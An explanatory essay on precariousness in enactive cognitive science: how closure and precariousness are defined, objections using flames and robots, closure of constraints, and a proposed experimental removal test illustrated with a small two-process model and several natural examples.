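# Precariousness in enactive theory: what it means for a self-sustaining network of processes, and whether software can have it

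## Why enactive theory needed the idea of precariousness

Precariousness is a concept from the enactive approach, a school of thought in cognitive science and the philosophy of biology that explains mind by starting from the living body. Roughly, a network of processes is precarious when the processes keep one another going and each would stop or run down without the network. Enactive philosophers count this among the differences between a living cell and a crystal, which also holds its shape over time but does nothing to stay in existence. The approach goes back to the 1991 book *The Embodied Mind*, by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. As Villalobos and Ward point out in *Living Systems* (2015), other writers have since used the word "enactive" for theories of perception and action that give biology no special place. Precariousness belongs to the strand that starts from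 how living systems are organised.

### A loop of processes in the cell

The standard example is a single cell, whose membrane and internal reactions depend on each other. The membrane, a thin skin that lets only some molecules through, keeps together the catalysts that certain reactions need. Without it, the catalysts would drift apart and the reactions would run at a very different rate or not at all. The membrane, in turn, would not last without the cell's metabolism, which supplies the material that repairs it.

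*The Enactive Approach* (Di Paolo and Thompson, 2014) describes how an observer could find such a loop without knowing in advance that it was there. It imagines a scientist who watches several processes. A process is any ongoing activity she can pick out and track, such as a chemical reaction, the repair of a membrane, or the regulation of a room's temperature. She interferes with one process and looks for regular effects on the others.

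When she disturbs one process, another may change but continue. If she turns the dial on a thermostat, for example, the room settles at a different temperature, but regulation goes on. This is a contextual effect. If the other process stops altogether, as temperature regulation does when she unplugs the air conditioning, then the process she disturbed is an enabling condition for it, meaning that it does not happen without that process. She draws an arrow from the process she disturbed to the one that stopped. Each arrow holds only for the circumstances in which she found it.

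As the diagram fills up, she may notice a group of processes in which each process has at least one arrow arriving from another member and at least one leaving for another member, possibly the same one. Di Paolo and Thompson call this property operational closure. In the cell, the arrow from membrane to reactions and the arrow from reactions back to membrane are enough to satisfy it.

A closed network can still depend on things outside it, be affected by outside events, and produce things that its own processes don't depend on. A plant, for example, needs sunlight to photosynthesise, so its diagram has an arrow from the sun, but no arrow runs back because the sun doesn't depend on the plant. The sun is therefore an external enabling condition, or external support. Such support can sometimes keep a process going after its network has gone.

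Di Paolo and Thompson accept that a scientist's history, tools and purposes decide which processes she puts on the diagram. If she had left out the membrane, she would probably have missed the closure of the cell, and she may discover later that the loop is part of a larger one. But whether the processes on the diagram enable one another is a matter of fact, which her preferences cannot change. The circles on the diagram stand for activities, but Hirota, Saigo and Taguchi (2023), in *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory*, describe how readers slip into seeing them as parts, like the boxes in a drawing of a computer's architecture.

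### From metabolism to autonomy

The idea that a living thing has to keep itself going is older than the enactive vocabulary. Enactive writers usually take it from the philosopher Hans Jonas, author of *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Jonas started from metabolism. An organism constantly exchanges matter with its surroundings, so its material keeps changing, yet this exchange is how it remains the same organism. When the exchange stops, the organism is nothing more than the matter it contains at that moment, and it is dead.

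Jonas concluded that an organism has a kind of freedom, since its form does not depend on any particular batch of matter, but that it must always have some matter and keep getting more. Di Paolo (2008), in *Extended Life*, calls this combination a "needful freedom". He reports Jonas's view that later forms of life gained more of this freedom in exchange for greater precariousness. For example, an animal that can move and see can find food at a distance, but it may starve before reaching it.

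Jonas had no scientific account of how matter could organise itself this way. Two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Varela, supplied one in the early 1970s and called it autopoiesis, or self-production. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, restate the definition as two requirements on a network of processes that produce components. The first is self-production, which means that the components interact to continuously regenerate the network that produces them. The second is self-distinction, which means that the components mark the network off as a concrete unity in the space where it exists. A cell meets both requirements, since its metabolism makes the membrane that bounds it. A crystal growing in a supersaturated solution meets neither in full. It organises itself, has integrity and persists, but it forms once and then settles into a steady state,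 without a network that it keeps regenerating.

Autopoiesis is a theory about chemistry. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), Varela generalised it because he saw the same circular pattern in the nervous system and in immune networks, whose processes do not manufacture one another as a cell's do. He called the general property autonomy and identified it with closure. His definition, quoted in *Embodied cognition and circular causality* (Vernon, Lowe and colleagues, 2015), has two conditions. The processes must depend on one another recursively for their own generation and realisation, and together they must make up a unity that an observer can recognise in the domain where they exist. *Making Sense of Sense-Making* (Thompson and Stapleton, 2009) lists a third condition, that the processes determine which interactions with the world are possible for the system. It adds that autonomy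 can also be described concretely, by its energy requirements, as well as formally.

Varela wrote of "organizational closure" in 1979, but he and others later mostly used "operational closure". Vernon and colleagues keep both, and reserve the older phrase for closed systems that also build themselves. Theoretical biology has other ideas of closure too. In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) list eight related notions from different research programmes and complain that, with so many in use, people often confuse organizational closure with feedback loops, self-organisation or recursive algorithms. The enabling arrow helps to distinguish closure from feedback. A feedback loop is not operationally closed if it consists entirely of contextual effects, in which each part alters how the other runs but neither would stop without the other.

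Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, brought the two lines of thought together. In their view, Jonas lacked an empirical theory of self-production, and most scientists who wrote about self-production described it only from the outside, as one more physical mechanism. Their summary of Jonas calls the organism a "precarious existence", using a word that later became a technical term. The organism is always under threat, must act to avoid perishing, and depends for this on the very matter that puts it at risk. But although enactive writers in 2002 described living systems as precarious, they did not yet make this part of the definition. The definition of autopoiesis that *Life after Kant* gives a few pages later has the familiar two conditions and no clause about risk.

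### Why closure alone was too weak

If a theory requires closure but not precariousness, very simple systems can meet the requirement. Di Paolo and Thompson take their example from cellular automata, which are simple computer worlds made of a row or grid of cells (not biological ones), each in one of a few states. At every tick, a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its neighbours. Once the automaton reaches equilibrium, each cell returns to the same state at every tick because the cells around it do too, so their dependencies form a closed network.

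In a toy example, cells form a ring, and each cell will be black at the next tick if it and both its neighbours are black now, and white otherwise. If every cell starts black, every cell stays black. Each cell depends on its neighbours to stay black, and they depend on it, which is all that closure requires. Yet the ring, left alone, will stay black forever. Nothing in it wears out, and no cell has to make up for another's failure. If this ring counts as autonomous in the same sense as a bacterium, the word has lost most of the meaning Varela wanted it to have.

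Di Paolo had made the point earlier about Bittorio, a ring-shaped automaton from *The Embodied Mind*, and about self-sustaining patterns of activity in artificial neural networks. He wrote that these may well be operationally closed under a suitable interpretation. But they lack precariousness if the update rules are counted among the processes, because the pattern does nothing to keep the rules in force, and they would go on operating whatever happened to it. In a living cell, nothing guarantees that the reactions will continue, because they are among the things that their own activity has to sustain.

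The argument depends on that choice of processes, which is open to dispute. If the process is instead "this cell's staying black", the toy ring looks fragile, because turning one cell white turns its neighbours white at the next tick, then their neighbours, until no black remains. So whether a cellular automaton is fragile seems to depend on how its processes are described. Di Paolo returned to the matter in *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023), which uses the glider, a moving pattern in another cellular automaton, as a toy model of fragility. The black ring still establishes the more modest point that a set of processes can pass the test for closure even though none of them tends to run down.

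Di Paolo added the condition of precariousness in 2008 to exclude such cases. It requires that each process in the network would run down or stop without the network, other physical circumstances being equal. In current enactive usage, an autonomous system is both operationally closed and precarious, which is a stricter definition than Varela's from 1979. Each cell in the black ring only reinforces its neighbours' states, whereas each process in a precarious network is running down and the activity of the others delays its stopping. Di Paolo and Thompson describe the system as "always decaying" and as needing energy and matter from outside to keep going. This description resembles Jonas's account of the organism as free in its form but dependent on matter.

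The older theory had a second gap, which the idea of precariousness does not fill. A system either has an autopoietic organisation or has disintegrated, with no degrees in between. Di Paolo argued in a 2005 paper that nothing in this definition implies that an autopoietic system will act to improve its chances of survival. A system with no means of compensating for disturbance could still be autopoietic, though perhaps not for long, while nothing in its surroundings interfered with its self-production. Varela's favourite example, the bacterium that swims towards a higher concentration of sugar, does act to improve its chances, and the definition of autopoiesis does not explain this behaviour. Di Paolo called the missing capacity adaptivity. An adaptive system regulates its own states and its relation to its surroundings so that it turns back from conditions in which it would cease to exist.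 A precarious system need not be adaptive, because it may decay without doing anything to prevent it.

### What the idea is meant to support

Enactive philosophers use precariousness and adaptivity to explain how things can go well or badly for a system itself, and not only for its owner or an observer. A jammed cash machine has failed by the bank's standards, but Weber and Varela argue that a bacterium that runs out of sugar has failed by its own. On their account, sucrose is food, and more of it is better than less, only because there are organisms whose continued existence depends on taking it in. If an organism would continue to exist whatever happened to it, nothing could be better or worse for it in this way. Precariousness is supposed to make loss possible, and adaptivity to let the system respond as loss approaches. Enactive writers call the result sense-making, which means that the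 system acts towards its surroundings according to what they mean for its own continuation. Di Paolo defines cognition as sense-making in a system's interactions with its environment, so on his account whether a system is cognitive depends partly on whether it is precarious.

Some who accept the biology reject the conclusion. Villalobos and Ward observe that nobody thinks a candle flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve its existence, and they ask why living things should be different. Maturana's own version of the theory has the same circular organisation but no purposes or norms, and in their view enactivists cannot derive purposes from that organisation merely by describing it. Di Paolo and Thompson agree that closure alone does not produce purposiveness or norms, so the disagreement moves to precariousness, where the candle is also a problem. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax,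 the burning vapour gives off the heat, and if either process stopped, the other would soon stop too. The flame therefore seems to be both closed and precarious, yet few people would say that it has interests. Using the candle against precariousness extends the objection by Villalobos and Ward, which is directed at circular organisation. An enactivist can answer that a flame is not adaptive, but then much of the explanation depends on adaptivity rather than precariousness.

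Whether a system is precarious is a narrower question than whether anything matters to it. Di Paolo and Thompson say an observer can establish autonomy step by step, by intervening on processes and seeing which ones stop. Someone who agrees with Maturana about purposes can follow the same steps and get the same answer.

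## What the definition says, clause by clause

Enactive writers have worded the precariousness condition in more than one way, and the differences can change whether a particular system meets it. One standard wording is in *Extended Life*, which Di Paolo published online in December 2008 and in print in 2009. The other is in a 2014 chapter by Di Paolo and Thompson. *Participatory Sense-Making*, a 2007 paper on social interaction by De Jaegher and Di Paolo, had already defined the condition in nearly the same words as *Extended Life*.

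| | Di Paolo, *Extended Life* | Di Paolo and Thompson |
|---|---|---|
| What goes missing | the "organization of the system" | the "enabling relations" that the closed network establishes |
| What remains | "isolated constituent processes" | "a process belonging to the network" |
| What stays the same | an "otherwise equivalent physical situation" | no such phrase in the definition |
| What happens | the processes "will tend to run down or extinguish" | the process "will stop or run down" |

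In 2009 Di Paolo used "precarious" to describe circumstances and the closed network as a whole. The 2014 chapter also applies it to single processes, so an observer can ask whether a particular process is precarious.

The logical form is the same in both. A closed network is precarious if every process in it would stop or run down were the network's enabling relations absent and physical conditions otherwise the same. Because this condition concerns what would happen without those relations, a network can be precarious while it is running perfectly well.

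### Which processes, and without what

Neither wording contains the word "all", so "a process belonging to the network" could mean any process or just one. Di Paolo and Thompson evidently mean every process, because they go on to say that each constituent process naturally tends to stop. They also say that a single process is not precarious if it would survive on external support. That leaves open what to call a network in which most processes are precarious and one is not.

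The definition of closure suggests that the observer can treat the durable process as external support and check whether the other processes still form a loop, though this is an inference and not a reported position. Suppose A enables B, B enables C, and C enables A, but C would continue without the other two. Once C is treated as external, neither remaining process enables A, so no closed network remains that could be precarious. But if B also enables A, then A and B still form a loop, and that smaller network may be precarious.

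An observer draws an enabling arrow by disturbing one process at a time, whereas precariousness concerns the loss of everything that the network supplies to a process. In *Extended Life*, this means losing the organisation, which a chemist could bring about by breaking open a cell in a dish. The molecules would all still be there, but they would no longer be arranged as a cell. In the 2014 wording, it means losing the support that the process was getting from the others. The organisation can be lost before all of this support is, because enzymes that the cell made earlier are still in the dish and still work. The reactions will eventually fail because nothing replaces the enzymes, so an observer who looks too early may wrongly conclude that the reactions don't need the cell.

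### What "otherwise equal physical conditions" holds fixed

The phrase comes from De Jaegher and Di Paolo and is meant to ensure that a process stops because the network is missing, not for some other reason. A plant in a dark cupboard stops photosynthesising, but this shows only that it needs light. The opposite mistake is to take away a cell's metabolism and then pump in the compounds it used to make. A reaction that continues under those conditions has external support that it did not have before.

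The phrase must mean that only conditions independent of the network stay fixed, such as the surrounding temperature, the sunlight and the nutrients arriving from outside. It cannot cover everything except the enabling relations, because a cell's own processes maintain its internal acidity and salt concentration. An experimenter who held those constant would be doing much of what the network does. Di Paolo and Thompson leave the phrase out of their definition, but they ask whether the process could exist by itself in the circumstances that the network's absence creates, which has much the same effect.

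They also write that a precarious process stops "whatever the complex configuration of enabling conditions". A milder reading of this phrase fits the rest of their discussion better than a literal one. On the milder reading, the process stops once the network's contribution is gone, however complicated the mixture of supports. Precariousness is then relative to surroundings, and a reaction can be precarious in a pond bacterium but not in a well-stocked laboratory vessel. Read literally, the phrase would mean that no outside support could ever replace the network. Hardly anything in a cell would then qualify, because biochemists routinely run cellular reactions in test tubes by supplying the ingredients themselves.

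### "Stop", "run down" and "tend to"

Some processes stop almost as soon as they lose their support, as temperature regulation does when someone unplugs the air conditioning. Others decline first, like a clock that nobody winds. The definition covers both. It has to include gradual decline because a cell's membrane persists for a time after repair stops.

But "run down" needs a time limit. Di Paolo and Thompson concede that all material processes are precarious "if we wait long enough", so if ending eventually were enough, every closed network made of matter would qualify. The process has to end sooner than it would have with the network in place, and because the network is gone. How much sooner is a matter of degree, and neither text gives a figure. Di Paolo says only that the component processes would not be "durable enough" without the conditions that the rest of the network sustains.

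A process may also slow down without stopping. Enzymes, the catalysts in a cell, mostly speed up reactions that could happen anyway. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, point out that without its enzyme such a reaction might take centuries. Because the reaction has not strictly stopped, an observer could record the enzyme's loss as a merely contextual effect. It is sensible to include the rate in the description of the process, because a reaction fast enough to supply the cell does stop when the enzyme is lost.

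The two texts seem to disagree about how strong the claim is, but their claims are compatible if they describe different situations. In the 2009 text, isolated processes "tend to" run down, which allows for exceptions. In the 2014 text, a precarious process "necessarily stops", so a single process that kept going would be a counterexample. Yet Di Paolo and Thompson also write of each process's natural tendency to stop. While the network is running, the other processes keep that tendency in check. Once the network has gone, nothing does, and the process stops. "Necessarily" should then mean that the process is physically bound to stop in those circumstances, not that it would stop in any circumstances.

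### Whether closure already implies precariousness

Di Paolo and Thompson raise the worry that the condition of precariousness adds nothing to their definition. In a closed network, every process has an enabling condition inside the network, and a process stops without its enabling conditions. It seems to follow that every process would stop if the network disappeared, which is what precariousness requires.

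They reply that an observer may not have found all the enabling relations. A process with several arrows pointing to it may need all of them at once, or different subsets may each be enough. An arrow also holds only for the circumstances in which the observer found it. A process supported both by the network and from outside may therefore continue without the network, in which case it is not precarious.

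Suppose two burning logs lie side by side, and each stays alight only because the other keeps it hot. When an observer pulls either one away, the other goes out, so she draws an arrow from each log to the other. Someone then lights a gas burner underneath. The logs still heat each other, but either would now burn without the other, so neither log's burning is precarious while the burner is on.

The reply only partly succeeds. If the observer repeats her experiment with the burner lit, the remaining log keeps burning, and by the strict procedure she should erase the arrows. If all the arrows do hold in present circumstances, removing the whole network removes at least as much support as removing one process, so every process will stop unless a backup starts up only when the whole network has gone. Closure therefore implies precariousness, or very nearly, when an observer has drawn every arrow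 strictly and recently. The extra condition matters when arrows are out of date or mark one of several sufficient supports.

This also means that the reply about redundancy does not exclude the ring of black cells, which is the kind of trivial closure Di Paolo and Thompson discuss. Each cell in the ring stays black only while its neighbours do, and no outside process would keep it black if they changed. Excluding the ring requires Di Paolo's separate argument about the update rules.

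### Four properties that are easily confused with precariousness

Many things are breakable without being precarious. Montévil and Mossio observe that breaking a rock does not dissolve its parts, and that taking a computer apart does not make its components disintegrate. These parts do not depend on the whole to exist. Beer and Di Paolo likewise distinguish the fragility of a system from the fragility of its processes.

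Precariousness also differs from mortality. A radioactive atom will eventually decay, but it isn't precarious, because no network of processes was keeping it from decaying. And the definition sets no limit on how long a precarious network can last if its processes keep sustaining one another and its supplies don't run out.

Dependence on energy is too common to be the same thing as precariousness. An electric lamp goes out when the current fails, but the current is external support, and the lamp does nothing to keep it flowing. In the philosophy doctoral thesis *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) calls mere dependence on energy trivial because every process needs a flow of energy to continue.

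Finally, a system can stay far from thermodynamic equilibrium without any activity keeping it there. Equilibrium is the state in which no further change would happen by itself. Sugar in a jar of air could react with the oxygen and release a good deal of energy, but as Nave notes, it normally does so extremely slowly, and the jar can stand on a shelf for years. An organism has to work to stay out of equilibrium, but a candle flame also keeps itself out of equilibrium. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) draws on the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who calls what the flame does simple self-maintenance. Bacteria have recursive self-maintenance, which means that they switch between activities as their surroundings change.

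### The double negation

Di Paolo and Thompson say that a precarious network involves a "double negation". Each process tends to stop, which threatens the others because they depend on it, but their activity counteracts that tendency. In a cell, for example, neither the membrane nor the metabolism would last by itself, and the loop they form lasts only because each postpones the other's failure.

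For this reason Di Paolo considers precariousness part of what life is, not a defect in it. Without precarious conditions, he writes, life "would not be life at all" but "indifferent permanence". He adds that the form of a system's activity depends on the particular decay it must counteract. All systems far from equilibrium need material resources, but a precarious autonomous system must also respond to the way its own material fails. He and Thompson infer that no functional description can fully capture precariousness, a claim that matters most for simulations.

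Their account of the double negation also includes a danger that the definition does not cover, which is harm from excess rather than from stopping. They say an organic process that ran unchecked would kill the organism. Nave describes a case of this kind, in which a cell's metabolism raises the osmotic pressure inside it. The rising pressure makes the membrane more permeable, so more waste flows out and the pressure falls. Here one process restrains another whose effects would otherwise build up. This restraint may be just as important to the cell's survival, but it does not show that the restrained process would stop by itself, which precariousness requires.

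### Nave's objection

Nave accepts that organisms are precarious but argues that closure among precarious processes fails to describe the way in which they are. Nave's main counterexample is a robot that plays swingball, a garden game in which players hit a ball on a cord attached to a pole. The robot plays alone. If it stops hitting, the ball slows down and hangs from its cord. If the ball stops coming round, nothing triggers the robot's next stroke. Each process enables the other and would stop without it, even with the power still on, so the pair is operationally closed and precarious. A robot that adjusted its stroke to the wind would begin to look adaptive as well. Nave thinks it would be a mistake to say that such a system has goals of its own. The water cycle, tornados and the convection currents in a heated liquid pose the same problem for the definition.

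In Nave's view, the robot and ball differ from an organism in two ways. Neither the hitting nor the circling helps to secure the electricity that both need. And the robot, pole and ball would stay intact if the power went off, because only their movement depends on the flow of energy. A cell's structure also depends on a flow of energy, because the enzymes and membranes that make metabolism possible fall apart without it.

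The control centre of Britain's electricity grid is a more elaborate example. It keeps the transmission network at 400 kilovolts and runs on electricity itself, so in a weak sense it depends on its own success. If it failed and its backup generators ran out, it would stop, but its transistors and copper wires would remain, and it could resume when the supply returned. A cell that goes without matter and energy for long enough decays beyond repair. Nave says that the control centre depends on its own activity to keep working, whereas a cell also depends on its activity to keep existing.

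Nave criticizes the enactive definition for leaving structures in the background. An engineer can describe how a machine's parts move while taking the parts themselves as given. An enactivist who describes a cell's processes this way, taking its enzymes and membrane for granted, leaves out the mutual dependence between what the cell is made of and what it does.

### Closure of constraints

Nave prefers an alternative from the theoretical biologists Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno. It moves closure from processes to constraints, which are roughly the structures that channel processes without being used up in them. Nave still advocates it, according to the page for the *Brain Inspired* podcast episode *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*.

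Montévil and Mossio define a constraint relative to a process and a time scale. Suppose that a process turns A into B over a characteristic time τ. Then C is a constraint on that process if it meets two conditions at time scale τ:

- The process is different, as far as B is concerned, under the influence of C than without it.
- The aspects of C that make this difference stay the same through the process.

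Blood vessels meet both conditions for the transport of oxygen. They carry it close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse, and they keep their shape while it travels. An enzyme meets both conditions for the reaction it speeds up. It changes briefly when it binds to a molecule but returns to its original configuration by the end of the reaction.

Over longer periods, constraints wear out, and something has to repair or replace them. A constraint C₁, acting at time scale τ₁, depends on C₂ if C₂, at another time scale τ₂, constrains a process that produces the aspects of C₁ that matter for its role. Enzymes, for example, depend on ribosomes, which build proteins, and on messenger RNA, which carries the sequence to build. Neither is consumed in making the enzyme. This dependence differs from that in a chain of reactions, where one reaction supplies the raw material for the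 next, but the enzyme that catalyzes one need not help make the enzyme that catalyzes another.

Moreno and Mossio's definition of closure, which Nave quotes, requires each constraint in the set to depend directly on at least one other, and at least one other to depend on it. The pattern of arrows is the same as in operational closure, but the arrows now connect structures, and an arrow means that one structure is needed to make or repair another. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that, because constraints act, decay and regenerate over different lengths of time, a precarious, self-maintaining organisation can exist only across time and not at an instant.

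The robot and its ball clearly fail this requirement, since neither helps make or repair the other. Nave also considers a harder case, in which an automatic digger cuts a channel through poor soil. Water runs down the channel and turns a wheel, the wheel powers the digger, and the digger keeps re-cutting the channel as it collapses. The channel is a precarious constraint that helps power its own repair. There is still no closure of constraints, because the wheel and the digger are stable structures that nothing in the arrangement maintains. In a cell, by contrast, the enzymes, ribosomes and membrane are all products of a network that they help keep running.

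A tornado fails for another reason. Nave describes it as a single constraint and the process that regenerates it, with no set of constraints maintaining one another and no influence over the conditions that feed it. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, think closure of constraints is highly unlikely to occur outside biology, but they call it controversial whether self-organising physical systems have some simpler form of self-determination. Justin Garson objects that closure of constraints also fits many simple systems that intuitively are not alive. Montévil and Mossio themselves do not claim that closure is necessary and sufficient for being a biological system.

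### What an enactivist can reply

Earlier enactive texts suggest an answer to Nave, although it is an inference from those texts and not a position they state. Enactivists do not have to treat structures as fixed. Di Paolo and Thompson call the cell's membrane "a precarious process" that depends on repair, and Nave agrees that a biological structure is a slow process seen over a short period. A complete map of a cell would therefore include the upkeep of its enzymes and membrane.

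This improves the description of the cell but does not exclude the robot. An observer can add the persistence of the robot's arm to her diagram, but the arm lasts whether or not the robot plays, so its persistence counts as external support. The hitting and the circling still depend on each other in a closed loop. To exclude this loop, the enactivist must also require the network to maintain the structures that carry out its processes, which is close to what Montévil and Mossio propose.

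An enactivist could reply that the definition always required self-construction. Di Paolo writes in *Extended Life* that a precarious autonomous system produces its own preconditions and intervenes in its own material. *Making Sense of Sense-Making* includes openness to matter and energy in the definition of an autonomous system, and describes basic autonomy as the ability to manage that flow to regulate "internal self-constructive processes" and exchanges with the environment. The robot doesn't construct any part of itself, so it fails this standard. But an enactivist who gives this reply concedes the main point to Nave, because self-construction, rather than the clause about processes stopping, now separates the robot from the cell.

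Alternatively, one could accept that the robot and ball are precarious but deny that precarious closure is enough for having goals. This would keep the idea as broad as enactivists want. De Jaegher and Di Paolo apply autonomy to encounters between people, which can sustain themselves for a time without making any material parts, and a definition based on producing and repairing structures does not easily cover such cases. But precariousness would then explain less about why things matter to an organism. The enactive definition would also still not distinguish precarious activity from precarious structure, although in a system made of durable parts the activity may be precarious when the structure is not.

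## How to test whether a system is precarious

Di Paolo and Thompson describe in detail how an observer finds a closed network. They also give a criterion for precariousness but say little about how to apply it. López-Díaz and Gershenson have since proposed a six-step workflow that biologists could use to test closure in the laboratory. The seven steps below draw on both sources. The last three make up the removal test, which shows what happens to a process when its network is gone and other physical conditions stay the same. They follow from the definition of precariousness, not from a published protocol.

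### The seven steps

1. Choose a level of description. The observer decides what she is studying, how finely, and where she will provisionally put its edge. López-Díaz and Gershenson want her to declare this at the start, because closure is always a hypothesis about a particular target. If her level is too coarse, a whole cell is one process and there is nothing to connect. If it is too fine, she is following single molecular collisions, none of which lasts long enough to test.

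2. List the processes, and say what counts as each one continuing. She may leave out a process that completes a loop, or describe one so loosely that almost nothing would count as its stopping. "The reaction occurs" and "the reaction makes enough material to repair the membrane" can get different verdicts. Outside supports, such as sunlight or mains electricity, belong on the list too, and she should mark them as external.

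3. Find the enabling relations by intervening. She chooses what to disturb and how hard. If she disturbs a process too gently, she may see only a contextual effect and miss an enabling arrow. Her intervention may also be "fat-handed", which means that it hits several processes at once. Heating a cell to disable one enzyme, for example, disables many others. And two processes may stop together because both need a third, as a lamp and a radio do in a power cut, although neither enables the other. López-Díaz and Gershenson recommend controls for fat-handed interventions and for common causes.

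4. Identify the closed set. She checks that every member has an arrow arriving from another member and one leaving for another. Brown and Vittadello (2024), in *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs*, prove that every closed set contains at least one cycle, a route along the arrows that returns to its start. But the check also admits processes that lie outside any cycle. Suppose A and B enable each other, D and E enable each other, and C depends on B and enables D. All five pass, although nothing that C, D or E does helps A or B. The observer should therefore look for the cycles themselves.

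5. Remove the network's support from one process. She must take away everything that the other members supply, and then repeat the experiment for each of them. Stored products can mislead her, as leftover enzymes can in a broken cell. Brown and Vittadello give the example of a reaction that looks independent of another only because the system has a large stock of the molecule that the other makes.

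6. Keep outside conditions fixed. She has to decide which conditions are independent of the network, and she can go wrong by taking one away or by adding one. Brown and Vittadello point out that a cell needs ribosomes to build protein chains, whereas a chemist can join up such chains without any. An arrow that holds in the cell may therefore not hold in the laboratory. An untouched copy of the system in the same surroundings is a useful control, because if it stops too, the surroundings are probably to blame.

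7. Watch for a stated time. If she stops too early, a slow decline looks like independence, and if she waits long enough, everything stops. Montévil and Mossio usually take the time scale from the decay itself. A quantity that shrinks in proportion to exp(−t/τ) has a time scale of τ, the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. How long the whole activity lasts is a poor guide. A bacterium may go on digesting milk sugar indefinitely, but the relevant time is how long it takes to digest a given amount.

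López-Díaz and Gershenson end their workflow by repeating the analysis with other levels, edges and time scales. They want the observer to report several kinds of evidence, including whether the network can regenerate the part in question and how much comes from outside, rather than just a yes or no.

### A network of two processes

A small invented model makes the later steps concrete. Two processes have levels x and y. Each level rises at a rate that depends on the other and falls in proportion to itself:

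dx/dt = 2.5d × y²/(1 + y²) − d × x

dy/dt = 2.5d × x²/(1 + x²) − d × y

The constant d determines how fast a level falls when nothing new is produced. If d is 1 per hour, the level falls by about 63% in the first hour.

The network is at rest when production balances loss. If both levels equal z, this happens when 2.5z²/(1 + z²) = z. One solution is z = 0. For nonzero z, the equation simplifies to 2.5z = 1 + z², which has the solutions 2 and 0.5.

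When both levels are at 2, each process gains and loses 2d, and the network recovers from small disturbances. The balance at 0.5 is a tipping point. If both levels start at 0.6, production exceeds loss and they climb to 2, but if both start at 0.4, loss exceeds production and they sink to 0. The network cannot recover from 0, because neither process can start without the other. The tipping point is 0.5 only when the levels are equal. With x at 0.4 and y at 1.5, for example, both recover.

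An observer testing which processes enable which could easily intervene too gently. If she holds y at 1.5 instead of 2, x settles at 1.73, which looks like a contextual effect. But if she holds y at 0, x runs down completely, so y enables x. Holding x at 0 makes y run down in the same way, so x also enables y and the two form a closed loop.

She cuts all mutual support while both levels are at 2. Each then follows 2 exp(−dt). With d at 1 per hour, both are at 1.21 after half an hour and reach the tipping point of 0.5 at t = ln 4/d, or about 1.39 hours. If she reconnects them before then, both climb back to 2. If she reconnects them later, they keep falling. Both processes are therefore precarious. If d were a thousand times smaller, they would take about 58 days to reach the tipping point, and after a day she would see a drop of just over 2%.

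Suppose the surroundings include a supply that feeds x at a constant rate s. When she removes y, the equation for x becomes dx/dt = s − dx, and x settles at s/d. Because x continues, it fails the strict test, which does not count a process as precarious if it survives on external support. If s is 2d, x settles at 2, the same level as in the unfed network. If s is 0.1d, x settles at 0.1, which counts as continuing if the process is defined as "some x is present", but not if it is defined as "x is at 0.5 or more".

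This result applies only to surroundings that contained the supply all along. If she turns the supply on when she removes y, she changes the environment in which she is testing x. With the supply on, y still depends on x but x no longer depends on y, so the two do not form a closed network.

### The test applied to five cases

A cell passes the test because its membrane and its metabolism each fail without the other. If the test also covers protein synthesis, the result depends on how long we observe the cell. A mature human red blood cell has no ribosomes and cannot replace its enzymes, yet it lasts about four months. Someone who watched it for only a week would wrongly conclude that its metabolism does not need protein synthesis.

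The cell's edge matters less. If the observer puts it at the membrane, the sugar in the blood is external support. If she widens the network to the whole body, the organs that keep blood sugar steady become members, and the sugar supply is partly internal. The cell's own processes depend on one another in both descriptions. (Spores and frozen cells, which can stop almost everything and start again, need separate treatment.)

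A candle flame also passes the test, if the processes are the burning of the vapour and the vaporising of the wax. Blowing it out is a fat-handed experiment, because the breath carries off both heat and vapour. Chilling the wick would be cleaner, because it cuts off the vapour and so stops the burning. The vaporising also depends on the burning, but the wax keeps giving off vapour for a few seconds after the burning stops, which is why a match held in the smoke can relight the candle. An observer who looked only during those seconds would think that the vapour does not depend on the flame.

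Whether a flame has closure depends on the kind of closure. Brown and Vittadello agree that candles have closure of processes, as do tornadoes, the water cycle and the convection cells that form in a heated liquid. *Life as Plasmas* excludes flames because it uses "closure" to mean closure of constraints, which it describes as the step "from a flame to a cell".

In a hurricane, strong winds speed up evaporation from a warm sea. The vapour condenses higher up and releases heat, the warmed air rises, the pressure below it falls, and the low pressure drives the winds. Hurricanes often die when they move over land, but this doesn't show that they are precarious, because it takes away the sea, which is external support. Wind shear, a sharp change of wind with height, is a better test because it can separate the storm's warm core from the surface winds while the sea stays warm. The storm then usually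 weakens. So a hurricane plausibly passes, provided that the observer allows enough time and lists the process as "evaporation fast enough to feed the storm", since some evaporation would continue in calm weather.

The whirlpool over a bath's plughole fails at an earlier step. Draining enables the whirlpool by concentrating whatever spin the water has. But the bath still drains if someone stills the whirlpool with a hand, so the whirlpool doesn't enable the draining. There is therefore no closed network to test for precariousness, even though the whirlpool vanishes when the water runs out.

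Not everyone would agree that a hurricane passes the test. *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction* (2025) classes tornadoes and convection cells as merely self-organising, and requires an autonomous system to produce its own semipermeable boundary. In *Towards an enactive origin of life*, the origin-of-life researcher Nathaniel Virgo thinks the emphasis on membranes was a mistake and finds the similarities between typhoons and cells more interesting than the differences. On this view, a network's limits need not coincide with a physical boundary, so an observer can still ask which processes belong to a hurricane's loop even though it has no membrane.

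In a talk abstract, *Enactivism and the Origins of Life*, Virgo also counts hurricanes and sand dunes as precarious, but by a different criterion. In the slides, a thing is precarious if the conditions for forming it differ from the conditions for maintaining it. The two-process model meets this criterion as well, because someone has to raise the levels past the tipping point to start the network, which then keeps them at 2. But a diamond also meets it, since it needs enormous pressure to form and very little to last, and no network of processes maintains a diamond. Virgo's criterion therefore cannot replace the removal test.

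A thermostat is the clearest example of how the verdict depends on which processes the observer lists. *Conscious enactive computation* (2018) describes the thermostat and the house as having "functional closure" because they form a feedback loop, but this does not settle whether they enable each other. Suppose the observer lists the thermostat's sensing and the room's staying warm. The sensing enables the warmth, but if she keeps the room at 20 degrees by other means, the thermostat goes on sensing, so the two processes do not form a closed network.

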